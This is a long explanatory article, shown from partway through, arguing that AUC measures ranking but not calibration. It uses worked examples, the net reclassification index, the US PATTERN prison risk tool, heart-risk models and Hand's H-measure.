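For model R, which has no spread, this is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Another proposed alternative is the coefficient of discrimination, the average score of people with the event minus the average score of people without it. For risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓.

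Cook also sees a use for the AUC. In *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (2018), Cook recommends that researchers first use a likelihood-based test, which depends on the predicted probabilities themselves, to see whether a new marker improves the model's fit. They should then check calibration with a plot and the calibration intercept and slope, and compute the AUC if they care about discrimination across the whole range of risk. Where doctors already use set risk categories, the next step is a table of how people move between them.

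## What goes wrong when scores are cut into several risk levels?

Many people who use a risk model never work with the score. A doctor may see only that a patient is at low, medium or high risk, with a different treatment for each level. A patient's level depends on where their score falls relative to the cut-offs, which the AUC of the scores does not measure.

### Levels of risk and classes of outcome

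"Low, medium, high" can describe bands of predicted probability for a single yes-or-no event, such as a heart attack, or ordered classes of the outcome itself, such as no harm, mild harm and severe harm. With bands, each person still either has the event or does not, so the ordinary AUC applies however many bands there are. With three outcome classes, the ordinary AUC does not apply until someone decides how to compare them, a problem the statisticians David Hand and Robert Till took up in 2001.

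*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) treats risk levels as if they were outcome classes. The paper criticises the way US government agencies quote the AUC to defend risk tools in criminal justice, child welfare and education. It discusses risk levels under the heading of multi-class classification and refers readers to Hand and Till for a modified AUC. But a modified AUC of that kind requires each person's actual class, and no one's outcome is "medium risk". An evaluator can only count how many people in the medium level had the event.

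### A score and its half

Their example illustrates the problem well, though. It compares a well-fitted score $r$ with $r' = r/2$, using the same two cut-offs to sort people into three risk levels. With $r$, everyone is in the right level. With $r'$, the low level contains both low-risk and medium-risk people, and the high-risk people are in the medium level. Halving the scores doesn't change their order, so the AUC is 1 for both and cannot show which one is well fitted.

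The illustration is flawed because a calibrated model with an AUC of 1 can give only scores of 0 and 1, so $r$ could not have a medium level.

The conclusion also holds when the AUC is below 1, because changing the scores without changing their order doesn't change the AUC. The example can therefore start from a calibrated model with an ordinary AUC. It has 1,000 people in three groups, with cut-offs at 15% and 30%.

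| People | Events | Correct score | Level | Halved score | Level after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 5% | low | 2.5% | low |
| 300 | 60 | 20% | medium | 10% | low |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | high | 25% | medium |

The 140 people with the event and 860 without it form 120,400 pairs. Of these, 74,700 are in the right order and 34,000 are ties, worth half a point each. The total is 91,700 points, so the AUC is 0.762 for both the correct scores and the halved ones.

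After the scores are halved, the low level holds 900 people, of whom 90, or 10%, have the event. The medium level holds the 100 people whose true risk is 50%, and the high level is empty. A third of the people in the low level have a true risk of 20% and belong in the medium level, but an evaluator who looked only at the low level's event rate might miss this, because 10% is under the 15% cut-off.

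Halving the model's predicted risks reduces net benefit from 58.8 to 41.2 per 1,000 people at the 15% cut-off, and from 28.6 to zero at the 30% cut-off, where nobody would be treated. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, its AUC would still be 0.91, but doctors following it would advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive surgery.

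### The AUC of the levels themselves

An evaluator could leave the scores aside and compute the AUC from the levels, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. With the correct scores this again gives 0.762, because each level holds exactly one group. With the halved scores it gives 0.65:

$$\frac{50 \times 810 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(90 \times 810 + 50 \times 50)}{120{,}400} = \frac{78{,}200}{120{,}400} \approx 0.65$$

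This version of the AUC does fall after the halving, because two groups have merged into one level, which raises the number of tied pairs from 34,000 to 75,400. Merging lowers the AUC in real tools too. In *The Effect of Sample Heterogeneity and Risk Categorization*, Howard (2017) used the risk distributions of 224,771 convicted offenders in England and Wales to study two tools that give continuous scores. The AUC fell when Howard grouped the scores into a few categories, especially when the categories held unequal numbers of people. Large categories produce many ties, and in the halved example one level holds 90% of people.

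But levels can be merged without being miscalibrated. Suppose a clinic uses the correct scores with a single cut-off at 30%. The low level holds 900 people with an average score of 10%, and the high level holds 100 people with an average score of 50%. The average score matches the observed risk in both levels, yet the AUC of the levels is 0.65, the same as for the halved scores.

A badly fitted model can also put everyone in the correct level. If a model scored the three groups at 14%, 16% and 31%, the AUC of the levels would be 0.762, but the model would give the people in the high level a risk of 31% when their actual risk was 50%. The AUC calculation uses only the order of the levels, so it cannot show whether the probability attached to each level is right.

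### Cut-offs set by probability and cut-offs set by percentile

The cut-offs of 15% and 30% are fixed probabilities. With cut-offs of this kind, miscalibration moves people from one level to another.

American heart-risk categories are one example. PREVENT, introduced in 2023, is the successor to the pooled cohort equations, the older US model of cardiovascular risk. *PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral* compares the two in Brazilian adults. They were about equally good at identifying people with calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, with AUCs of 0.78 for PREVENT and 0.79 for the older equations. Yet with the same cut-offs of 5%, 7.5% and 20%, PREVENT put 29.3% of the participants in a lower category than the older equations did, and 0.9% in a higher one. These figures don't show which model's probabilities are more accurate, because both models predict cardiovascular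 events, not calcium deposits. But according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, the older equations overestimate present-day risk by 40–80%.

An error of that size changes what a cut-off means. If the overestimate were the same at every level of risk, people scored at 7.5% by the older equations would have a true risk of between 4.2% and 5.4%. The old cut-offs of 5%, 7.5% and 20% would correspond to true risks of roughly 3%, 5% and 11–14%. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* replaced the older equations with PREVENT and divides the categories at 3%, 5% and 10%.

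Other tools set their cut-offs by percentile. In the 1,000-person example, the 600 people with the lowest scores would be low risk, the next 300 medium and the top 100 high. Halving every score then moves nobody to a different level, and neither does any other change that preserves the ranking, so the AUC of the levels stays at 0.762. But after halving, the average score in the high level is 25%, while half of its members have the event.

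Understating the risk of the high level does no harm if a hospital only needs to know which 100 patients to treat first. But if the hospital chooses a treatment for that level because it believes 25% of those patients will have the event, the treatment may be too mild.

Percentile levels have another weakness that recalibrating the scores would not fix. Suppose a second town has the same three groups, but everyone's true risk is half as large, and the model correctly gives them scores of 2.5%, 10% and 25%. Probability cut-offs rightly label nobody there as high risk. Percentile cut-offs still label 100 people as high risk, although their risk is only a little above that of the medium group in the first town. "High" then means high relative to the rest of the town, and a doctor who reads it as a fixed amount of risk will overtreat.

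### Why every added cut-off matters

Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, cite a result by Baker and colleagues that a single cut-off works as well as it can if the score at the cut-off is accurate, as long as true risk rises with the score. With a second cut-off, the scores have to be accurate there too.

Suppose a model gives the three groups scores of 5%, 20% and 25%. The first two are correct, but the third group's true risk is 50%. A clinic with a single cut-off at 15% selects the same 400 people as it would with the correct scores. If it adds a cut-off at 30% for a stronger treatment, the 100 people in the third group miss that treatment. The AUC is 0.762 with either set of scores.

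Comparing the medium level's observed risk with its limits would not reveal this error. The level now holds 400 people, 110 of whom have the event, so its observed risk is 27.5%. That is between the cut-offs of 15% and 30%, even though none of the 400 people has a risk near 27.5%.

Van Calster and Vickers simulated groups of 500,000 people to see how different errors in risk scores affect net benefit at different cut-offs. In their main example, the base rate was 20% and the AUC was 0.76. One error was scores that are too extreme. On the log-odds scale, the calibration line of such a model crosses the diagonal only once, so its scores are correct at only one point. When the calibration slope was 0.25, a severe case, that point was a score of 28%. The model had the same net benefit as a perfectly calibrated one at a cut-off of 28% and a lower net benefit at any other cut-off.

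They also looked for harm, by which they meant a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one.

| Error in the scores | Cut-offs at which the model could be harmful |
|---|---|
| Too low overall | below the base rate |
| Too high overall | above the base rate |
| Too extreme | on both sides of the base rate |
| Too close to the base rate | none |

Poor calibration did less damage when the cut-off was near the base rate and when the model had a higher AUC. But risk levels often have one cut-off below the base rate and another above it, and scores that are too extreme can do harm at both.

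Van Calster and Vickers found this pattern in a model for men who had had chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It predicts whether the remaining tissue is benign, in which case surgery has no benefit. The researchers developed it on 150 patients in Norway and tested it on 315 in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.77 and its calibration slope 0.53. For cut-offs up to 15%, and again between 65% and 90%, using the model was worse than handling every patient the same way, but correcting its probabilities removed this harm.

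If decisions depend on bands of scores, it makes sense to measure calibration over bands. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, start from the observation that a doctor rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% risk but does need to know whether a patient is above an 80% mark that calls for immediate attention. Their Cutoff Calibration Error is

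$$\max_{I}\;\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,s_i \in I}(y_i - s_i)\right|$$

where $I$ can be any interval of scores. For each interval, the formula takes the gap between the number of events and the sum of the scores, as a share of the whole population, and the measure is the largest such gap. (Their definition is for a whole population; this is the version for a sample.) In the expected counts of the example, the halved scores have an error of 0.07, because they predict 70 events where 140 occur. The model that is wrong only about the top group has an error of 0.025.

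Rossellini and colleagues prove that if a doctor applies any cut-off to the unadjusted scores, the expected loss exceeds that of the best rule that respects the scores' order by at most twice the calibration error. The guarantee is weaker within a single risk level, where the average error can be as large as the overall error divided by the share of people in that level. An overall error of 0.01 allows the average score in a high-risk level that holds 5% of the population to be wrong by 20 percentage points.

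### The net reclassification index

Researchers have tried to judge models directly by the risk levels they assign. In *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*, Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) explain that they did so because the AUC covers every possible cut-off, whereas doctors use models to place patients in a few categories that correspond to decisions. Cook's table of how people move between categories was the first step. In 2008 Pencina and colleagues proposed separate tables for people with and without the event, and the net reclassification index (NRI), a single number that summarises both.

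An evaluator sorts the same people into risk levels with an old model and a new one. For people with the event, moving up a level counts as an improvement and moving down as a mistake. For people without it, the reverse is true.

$$\text{NRI} = \big[P(\text{up} \mid \text{event}) - P(\text{down} \mid \text{event})\big] + \big[P(\text{down} \mid \text{no event}) - P(\text{up} \mid \text{no event})\big]$$

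In *Reporting standards are needed for evaluations of risk reclassification*, Pepe and Janes (2011) work through an example with 10,000 people and cut-offs at 5% and 20%.

| | People | Moved up | Moved down | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the event | 1,017 | 156 | 54 | 10.03% |
| Without the event | 8,983 | 692 | 1,351 | 7.34% |

The NRI is the sum, 17.4%. It is not the percentage of people who moved to a better level, because the two parts are shares of different groups. Pepe and Janes also object that a move from low to high counts the same as a move from low to medium, although the consequences for the patient may be very different.

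The index has a more serious fault when the new model is miscalibrated. Go back to the 1,000 people and let the old model be the one with the correct scores. The "new" model multiplies every score by 1.6, giving 8%, 32% and 80%. The order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.762. The Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.102 to 0.115. The 300 people whose true risk is 20% now score 32% and move from the medium level to the high level. They include 60 of the 140 people with the event and 240 of the 860 without it, so

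$$\text{NRI} = \frac{60}{140} - \frac{240}{860} \approx 0.43 - 0.28 = 0.15$$

At the 30% cut-off, the inflated model's net benefit is −14.3 per 1,000, compared with 28.6 for the correct scores. It is therefore worse than treating nobody, even though it is a clear improvement by this index.

This happens because moving a group with true risk $p$ up a level raises the NRI whenever $p$ is above the base rate, or equivalently whenever $p/(1-p)$ is greater than the ratio of people with the event to people without it. Here the base rate is 14%, so moving people with a 20% risk up a level raises the NRI wherever the cut-offs are. The 30% cut-off reflects a judgement that the stronger treatment is not worthwhile for someone at 20%, but the NRI does not take that judgement into account. Understating risk does lower the NRI in this example, to about −0.45 when the scores are halved.

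The blog post *Net Reclassification Index* (2015) makes the same point with a version of the index that has no risk levels and counts any rise or fall in a score. If the old model gives exactly the right probabilities to people in a high-risk group and a low-risk group, a new model can raise the high scores and lower the low ones by any amount and get a positive NRI, even though its predictions are strictly worse.

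Fitting a model to a small dataset can have an effect similar to exaggerating the scores. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, simulated 10,000 people followed for ten years for cardiovascular events and built a baseline model on 419 of them. They then added four markers unrelated to the outcome and tested both models on the other 9,581 people. The markers added noise to the predictions, and the AUC correctly fell by 0.012. But the NRI was positive and statistically significant, both without risk levels (0.129) and with one cut-off at 1% (0.023).

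The researchers repeated the exercise 100 times with different random groups of people. The version without levels was significantly positive in 62% of the repetitions, and the version with one cut-off in 82%. The change in AUC was never significantly positive. AUC was more reliable here because the noise had worsened the order of the scores. If the new model had only inflated the scores, AUC would not have fallen.

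Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015) conclude in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* that a large NRI may simply reflect a poorly fitting model, and that the AUC, net benefit and the Brier score cannot become large for that reason. Leening and colleagues, who include Pencina, accept in the title of their paper that the index requires calibrated models.

A review covered 51 papers that had used the technique within three years of its introduction. Almost half did not report whether their models were calibrated, and only 27% gave a reason for their choice of risk categories. In a commentary on the review, Pepe and Janes wrote that they would prefer researchers to report how the share of people in each level changes, separately for those with and without the event. In their example, the share in the high level rose by 8.4 percentage points among people with the event and fell by 0.5 points among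 people without it.

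## What happened when real risk tools were judged by AUC?

The First Step Act of 2018 requires the US federal prison service to put every prisoner in one of four risk levels: minimum, low, medium or high. The Department of Justice introduced a risk tool called PATTERN in 2019 to do this and has defended it by citing its AUC, which has stayed between about 0.75 and 0.80 for people close to release. Over the same years the department has corrected the scoring, redrawn the levels, and found that people of different races with the same score have different risks.

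### How PATTERN works

PATTERN adds up points. In the current version, 1.3, a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age and a man over 60 gets none. A long criminal record adds as many as 40 points, and completing more than ten programmes in prison takes off 12. A man's total can range from −22 to 109.

Men and women each have their own two scales, one for general reoffending and one for violent reoffending. General reoffending means any new arrest, apart from most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody within three years of release. Violent reoffending means a new arrest for a violent offence. Cut-offs turn each total into a risk level, and a person's final level is the higher of the two.

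*Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how a prisoner's risk level affects the credits they can earn and use. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk. The credits can bring forward their move to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement. Prisoners at medium or high risk need the warden's approval to use their credits. The cut-off between low and medium risk is therefore the most important.

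A PATTERN total is a number of points, not a probability, so a score of 40 can't be called too high or too low. To check the tool's fit, an evaluator has to test whether people in each risk level reoffend as often as the department expects, and whether a given total goes with the same risk for everyone.

### AUC as the primary metric

The Department of Justice's *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System*, the 2019 report that introduced PATTERN, used the AUC "as the primary metric". It explains an AUC of 0.5 as a 50% probability that the result is accurate, and an AUC of 1 as a 100% probability. This confuses ranking with accuracy. About 15% of the prisoners in the data went on to reoffend violently, so a tool that predicted no one would do so would be right about 85% of the time and still have an AUC of 0.5.

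A chart in the same report lists PATTERN as 15% more predictive than other tools, because its AUCs averaged about 0.785 and those of other American tools averaged 0.684. But a useless tool has an AUC of 0.5, not zero, so the ratio of two AUCs has no clear meaning. Measured from 0.5, PATTERN's lead would be 55%. The other tools' AUCs also came from studies of different people, and the AUC depends on the group. A fairer comparison uses the same prisoners. PATTERN ranked them well, but its AUC was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than that of BRAVO-R, the prison service's existing tool.

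The risk levels are harder to defend. The researchers say they set the cut-offs around the 47% base rate of general reoffending. The minimum level was meant to end at the score for a 10% risk, the low level at 24%, and the high level was meant to start at 80%. When they tested the tool on people who had left prison in 2014 and 2015, 32% of those in the low level reoffended, which is above its intended range, and 73% of those in the high level did, which is below its intended range.

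These figures are inconsistent. If the cut-offs had matched the stated risks, nobody in the low level would have had a risk above 24%, and nobody in the high level would have had a risk below 80%. Either the scores at the cut-offs corresponded to different risks than intended, or the researchers chose the cut-offs some other way. The AUC would be the same in both cases.

### Scoring errors

Some of PATTERN's early faults came from errors in its data and code, not from the choice of cut-offs. Consultants found these errors, according to the *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) from the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency. Correcting them changed 37 of the 60 weights that the tool gives to different answers. A provisional corrected version put about 11% of the men and 10% of the women then in custody in a different risk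 level. Yet the AUC of the men's general scale was 0.79 before the correction and 0.784 after.

Prison staff also calculated scores by hand. For more than 20% of prisoners, the recorded level differed from the one the prison service's own software gave. The AUCs in the validation reports come from scores that researchers calculated afterwards from prison records, so staff mistakes would not lower them. The department has since automated the scoring.

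### Changing the cut-offs

The National Institute of Justice acknowledged in the 2021 report that the AUC is of limited help in judging how accurate a tool is in everyday use, and that it does not show how accurate the high risk level is. The Institute also reported how many people in each level had reoffended.

Officially, each PATTERN cut-off was a multiple of the base rate. Between the first two versions, the multiple for the high level fell from 1.66 to 1.5 and the one for the minimum level from 0.25 to 0.2, but the share of prisoners in each level stayed about the same. The institute's consultants concluded that the multiples had been chosen to produce those shares. In effect the levels were percentiles, which may also explain why the 2019 figures are inconsistent with each other.

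In 2022 the department introduced version 1.3, with corrected weights. It kept the 2021 report's cut-offs for that version's violent scales but replaced those for the general scales. The table compares the old and new cut-offs for the men's general scale, using the same version 1.3 scores. The new figures come from the Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), and both sets of rates are for men released from prison in fiscal years 2016 and 2017.

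| Level | Points, 2021 set | Reoffended | Points, 2022 set | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 11 | 10–11% | −22 to 5 | 9% |
| Low | 12 to 32 | 30–31% | 6 to 39 | 33% |
| Medium | 33 to 44 | 52–54% | 40 to 54 | 63% |
| High | 45 to 109 | 74–75% | 55 to 109 | 80% |

A man with 35 points is classed as medium risk under the 2021 cut-offs and low risk under the 2022 cut-offs. The AUC of the scores was 0.79 under both sets, because the scores were the same.

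The department said it wanted the change to let more prisoners earn credits, reduce racial disparities in the levels, and keep the public safe. It estimated that the new cut-offs would raise the share of men in the two lower levels from 44% under the 2021 set to 55%. The share would rise from 32% to 43% among Black men and from 56% to 65% among white men. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite this episode as evidence that setting cut-offs is a policy choice. That seems right, since neither the AUC nor any other statistic can settle how likely a new arrest must be before a prisoner should lose the chance of early release. A calibration check can at least show how often people with scores near each cut-off are arrested again.

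### How often people in each level reoffended

The most recent validation of PATTERN, according to GAO in January 2026, is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019, before the prisons began using the tool, so the tool's effects on prisoners cannot have distorted the results.

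At the last assessment before release, the four scales had AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776 over three years. The report also allows a rough calibration check on the general scales. In 2022 the department had used the reoffending rates of earlier prisoners as projections for the new levels, and we can compare those projections with the reoffending rates of the 2019 group.

| Level | Men, projected | Men, observed | Women, projected | Women, observed |
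|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 8.7% | 9.6% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Low | 32.7% | 31.4% | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 62.9% | 58.9% | 61.6% | 55.8% |
| High | 80.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

The projections were close at the lower levels and up to six percentage points too high at the upper ones. By this test, PATTERN is reasonably well calibrated for prisoners as a whole, which its AUC could not have shown.

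But people at the edge of a level can have a risk far from its average. The institute also fitted a regression of reoffending on scores. The published figures are rounded, but they imply that a man who stays at 39 points, the highest score in the low level, has a risk of roughly 40–50%. That is well above the level's average of 31% and close to the risk of a man with 40 points, who counts as medium.

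Dividing the scores into levels also discards some of the ranking, as Howard found with the tools used in England and Wales. The AUC of the men's general scores was 0.775. The published rates and the share of men in each level give an AUC of about 0.745 for the four levels, and about 0.705 if the only distinction is between the two lower levels and the two upper ones. The department therefore quotes an AUC for a finer ranking than the one that decides who gets the extra credits.

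The word "high" also means different things on different scales. The men's violent scale had an AUC of 0.770, almost the same as the general scale's, but only 38.7% of men in its high level had a new arrest for a violent offence within three years. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make the same point with the data used to build the tool, in which the figure was 35%.

The level's rate is about twice the base rate of 18.9% and has been fairly stable, at 35% to 39% in four successive groups of prisoners, so calibration has not failed. The problem is the label and the cut-off. A reader who takes "high risk" to mean "more likely than not" will be wrong, and the level can override a low score on the general scale.

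The women's violent scale is less steady. Among women at its high level, 41% of those who left prison in fiscal 2017 reoffended violently, compared with 21% of those who left in fiscal 2019. The AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.745. Only about 56 women in the later group were at the high level, so chance may account for much of the drop in their reoffending rate.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues convert the AUC of the violent scales, 0.77 to 0.78, into an error rate of about 7.5%. Their formula assumes that all patterns of misclassification are equally likely, and its result is far too low. If a medium or high level counts as a prediction of violence, the predictions were wrong for about 35% of the men who left prison in 2019. These levels included 38% of the men who did not reoffend violently and missed 22% of those who did. Predicting no violence for anyone would have been wrong for only 19%. These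 results strengthen their main argument that the AUC is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Equal AUCs as proof of neutrality

The First Step Act also requires the Department of Justice to check that PATTERN is neutral between racial and ethnic groups. In *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), an update on the tool, the department called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs were nearly equal across groups. For general reoffending among men, the AUCs were 0.81 for white men, 0.78 for both Black and Hispanic men, and 0.83 for others.

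Nearly equal AUCs show that the tool ranks people about equally well within each group, but not that a given score means the same risk in every group. Suppose two groups have the same risks, and a tool gives the first group correct scores and the second group scores half as high as they should be. If each group consists of the 1,000 people from the halving example, the AUC is 0.762 in both. But with cut-offs at 15% and 30%, the tool classifies 100 people in the first group as high risk and nobody in the second.

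Comparing people across the groups shows the problem. A random person with the event from the first group is ranked above a random person without it from the second 90% of the time. When the groups are swapped, this happens only 62% of the time.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues dispute the department's claim on these grounds. They cite a 2019 paper by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, who found that equal AUCs within groups are not enough to show that a model is fair, because the AUC does not measure fit.

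The department's later analyses support them. Since 2021 its consultants have fitted regressions that predict reoffending from the score and the person's group. If the score meant the same for everyone, people with the same score would have the same predicted chance of reoffending, whatever their group. The table gives the National Institute of Justice's results for general reoffending in the 2019 group. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the group's average chance of reoffending and that of white people with the same score.

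| Group | AUC, men | Gap, men | AUC, women | Gap, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.799 | – | 0.775 | – |
| Black | 0.753 | −6.6 | 0.783 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic | 0.768 | −4.3 | 0.759 | −4.4 |
| Asian | 0.860 | −9.3 | 0.860 | −9.9 |
| Native American | 0.734 | +12.5 | 0.732 | +11.1 |

Black and white women are almost a perfect counterexample to the claim of 2020. Their AUCs are 0.783 and 0.775, yet a Black woman is about eight points less likely to reoffend than a white woman with the same score. Asian men have the highest AUC of any group of men, and the tool overstates their risk the most. (The figure for Asian women comes from only 96 people and is not statistically significant.)

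The tool is poorly calibrated between groups, which matters because everyone of the same sex faces the same cut-offs. In the two lower levels of the general scale, 53% of Native American men reoffended, compared with 26% of white men.

The direction of the error depends on the outcome. On the violent scale, Black men were 4.9 points *more* likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, so no single adjustment for race would correct both scales.

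All these figures also use arrests as the outcome. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the general scale overstates the risk of Black prisoners by more than the table shows. The prison service is trying to obtain data on new convictions, which might remove some of the difference, but that may take years.

Moving the cut-offs in 2022 narrowed the difference in how many Black and white men fall in the lower levels. It did not change the scores, so any score that overstated a Black man's risk before the change still does. The department did not claim that the change would solve this problem.

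### Risk tools in sentencing

PATTERN's fit can at least be checked, but there is little published evidence on the fit of most tools that inform sentencing. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies of 11 widely used tools, covering 597,665 people in seven countries. Only two of the studies reported a measure of calibration, and both were of Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending.

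Those two studies reported the ratio of expected to observed reoffenders, which is the inverse of the O:E ratio. In one study it was 1.90, so the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. In the other it was 1.30, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.96, which does not rule out perfect calibration. Two studies of one tool cannot show that sentencing tools in general overstate risk, and the lack of calibration results from the other 34 studies is no evidence that their tools are well calibrated.

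The ranking was often weak too. Fazel and colleagues gave most weight to the 16 studies with more than 500 participants and no tool developers among their authors. AUCs in these studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The PCRA had the highest pooled AUC, at 0.73, and no other tool's was above 0.66. The researchers judged 14 of the 16 to be at high risk of bias. AUCs tended to be higher in small studies and in those by a tool's own developers.

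Many of these tools are supposed to separate people by risk, so their low AUCs are reason enough for caution, even without checking calibration. But a respectable AUC is a weak defence of a tool, although it has been used as one. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues note that in *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court case over the use of the COMPAS tool in sentencing, the arguments about the tool's accuracy relied on the AUC.

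People also disagree about what counts as a good AUC. The National Institute of Justice calls a predictor strong if its AUC is at least 0.714 and moderate if it is at least 0.639. Fazel and colleagues declined to use such labels because published benchmarks are inconsistent and the right one depends on how the tool is used. They also wanted false positive rates reported more often. A false positive at sentencing can lead to a longer prison term, and the same AUC is compatible with many false positive rates.

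### Heart disease

Medical risk tools provide a cleaner test than criminal justice tools because their scores are probabilities and researchers have compared competing models on the same people. QRISK2 and NICE Framingham ranked British patients about equally well. At the same 20% treatment threshold, Framingham would have sent 96 more men in every 1,000 for treatment than QRISK2, which leaves calibration as the explanation.

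Something similar happened when American guidelines replaced the pooled cohort equations with PREVENT. The two models had almost the same AUC in the Brazilian comparison, but PREVENT estimates a lower risk for many people.

The 2026 guideline changed the cut-offs together with the model. After allowing for the older equations' overestimates, patients enter each of the first two risk categories at about the same true risk as before, and the third at a slightly lower one. Adopting PREVENT with the old cut-offs would have unintentionally raised the true risk required for treatment, and the almost identical AUCs would not have shown this.

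### Language models

Tests of language models have found errors in both directions. In the study by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4o mini typically ranked cases about as well as the better sentencing tools do, but it was poorly calibrated. Its probabilities were far off, and on many data sets the errors all ran in the same direction. Applying a fixed cut-off, such as 50%, to those probabilities could have selected far too many cases or far too few.

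Song and colleagues found the reverse with one of their monitors, which estimate whether a language model's answer will be right. On the AIME 2025 problems, it had a better Brier score than a simple baseline but a lower AUC than the best baseline, so its weakness was in ranking the answers. A developer who wants to send the ten most doubtful answers to a human checker should prefer the baseline with the higher AUC. A developer who wants to stop the model whenever its chance of success drops below 20% needs probabilities that are accurate around 20%, which neither the AUC nor the Brier score guarantees.

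Both studies used benchmarks, where no one acted on the scores. They show that a language model's ranking and calibration can differ in quality, often by a wide margin, but they don't measure how much harm this does in use.

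## Is this the fault that David Hand found in AUC?

No, Hand (2009) objected in *Measuring classifier performance* to how the AUC weighs false alarms against missed cases, and that objection holds even for a perfectly calibrated model. Halving every score normally leaves Hand's proposed replacement, the H-measure, unchanged, just as it does the AUC.

### What the AUC assumes about the cost of errors

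Hand starts from the cost of wrong decisions. Only the ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed case affects the choice of cut-off, so we can scale the two costs to add up to 1. A false alarm then costs $c$ and a missed case costs $1-c$. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, $c$ is 0.1. With a base rate of $b$, the average loss per person at a cut-off $t$ is

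$$L(c;t) = c\,(1-b)\,\text{FPR}(t) + (1-c)\,b\,\big[1-\text{TPR}(t)\big]$$

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. Flagging a person whose risk is $r$ costs $c(1-r)$ on average, and not flagging them costs $(1-c)r$, so flagging is cheaper when $r$ is above $c$. If the scores are calibrated, the best cut-off is therefore $c$ itself. Net benefit uses the same relation when it equates a 5% cut-off with 19 unnecessary treatments per missed case.

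Evaluators rarely know $c$, so Hand averages the lowest achievable loss over many possible values. The average depends on how much weight each value gets. Hand proved that one choice of weights leads to the AUC, and for a calibrated model those weights are the distribution of the model's scores.

In the halving example, the correct scores were 5% for 600 of the 1,000 people, 20% for 300 and 50% for 100, and the AUC was 0.762.

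| Value of $c$ | Weight | Lowest loss per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 43 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 82 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 70 |

For example, at $c = 0.05$ the best policy flags the top two groups. It raises 290 false alarms at 0.05 each and misses 30 cases at 0.95 each, so its loss is 43. The weighted average of the three losses is 57.4, which equals $1000 \times 2b(1-b)(1-\text{AUC})$.

The general proof is short. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the densities of the scores among people with and without the event, $F_1$ and $F_0$ the shares of each group scoring at or below a given value, and $f$ the density for everyone. In a calibrated model, $c\,f(c) = b\,f_1(c)$ and $(1-c)\,f(c) = (1-b)\,f_0(c)$, so

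$$\int \big[c(1-b)(1-F_0) + (1-c)\,b\,F_1\big] f\,dc = b(1-b)\int \big[f_1(1-F_0) + f_0F_1\big]\,dc = 2b(1-b)(1-\text{AUC})$$

Each of the two terms in the second integral is the chance that a random person with the event scores below a random person without it, which is $1-\text{AUC}$. The weights in Hand's own proof come from the actual frequency of the event at each score, so the proof doesn't require calibrated scores, and halving the scores doesn't change the weights.

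The weights differ between models. Suppose a second model cannot tell the 20% group from the 50% group and gives all 400 people a score of 27.5%. Its AUC has a weight of 0.4 on $c = 0.275$ and none on $c = 0.5$, where the first model's AUC had a weight of 0.1. But whether a false alarm is as bad as a missed case depends on the disease and its treatment, not on the model. Hand likens comparing models by AUC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

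This matters only when ROC curves cross. If one model's curve lies above another's everywhere, that model has the lower loss for every $c$ and the larger AUC. But curves often cross. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten data sets, only one of which had a classifier whose curve was highest throughout.

Hand also compared two models that predict whether bank customers will be good or bad risks. One used facts such as age and number of children, and the other used housing costs and loan payments. The second model had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567), but the first had the higher H-measure (0.038 against 0.035). Both models were close to useless and the gaps were small, so the example shows only that the two measures can rank models differently.

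### The H-measure

Hand's remedy is to choose the weights once for each problem and use them for every model. Ideally, the researcher chooses them from knowledge of the problem. As a default, Hand proposed the Beta(2,2) distribution, with density $w(c) = 6c(1-c)$, which is highest at $c = 0.5$ and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Hand rejected equal weights because they treat extreme ratios, such as a false alarm being a billion times as bad as a missed case, as no less plausible than the two being equally bad.

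If $L$ is the lowest loss averaged with these weights, then

$$H = 1 - \frac{L}{L_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss of a model whose scores are unrelated to the event. The best anyone can do with such a model is to flag everyone when $c$ is below the base rate and no one when it is above. H is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one.

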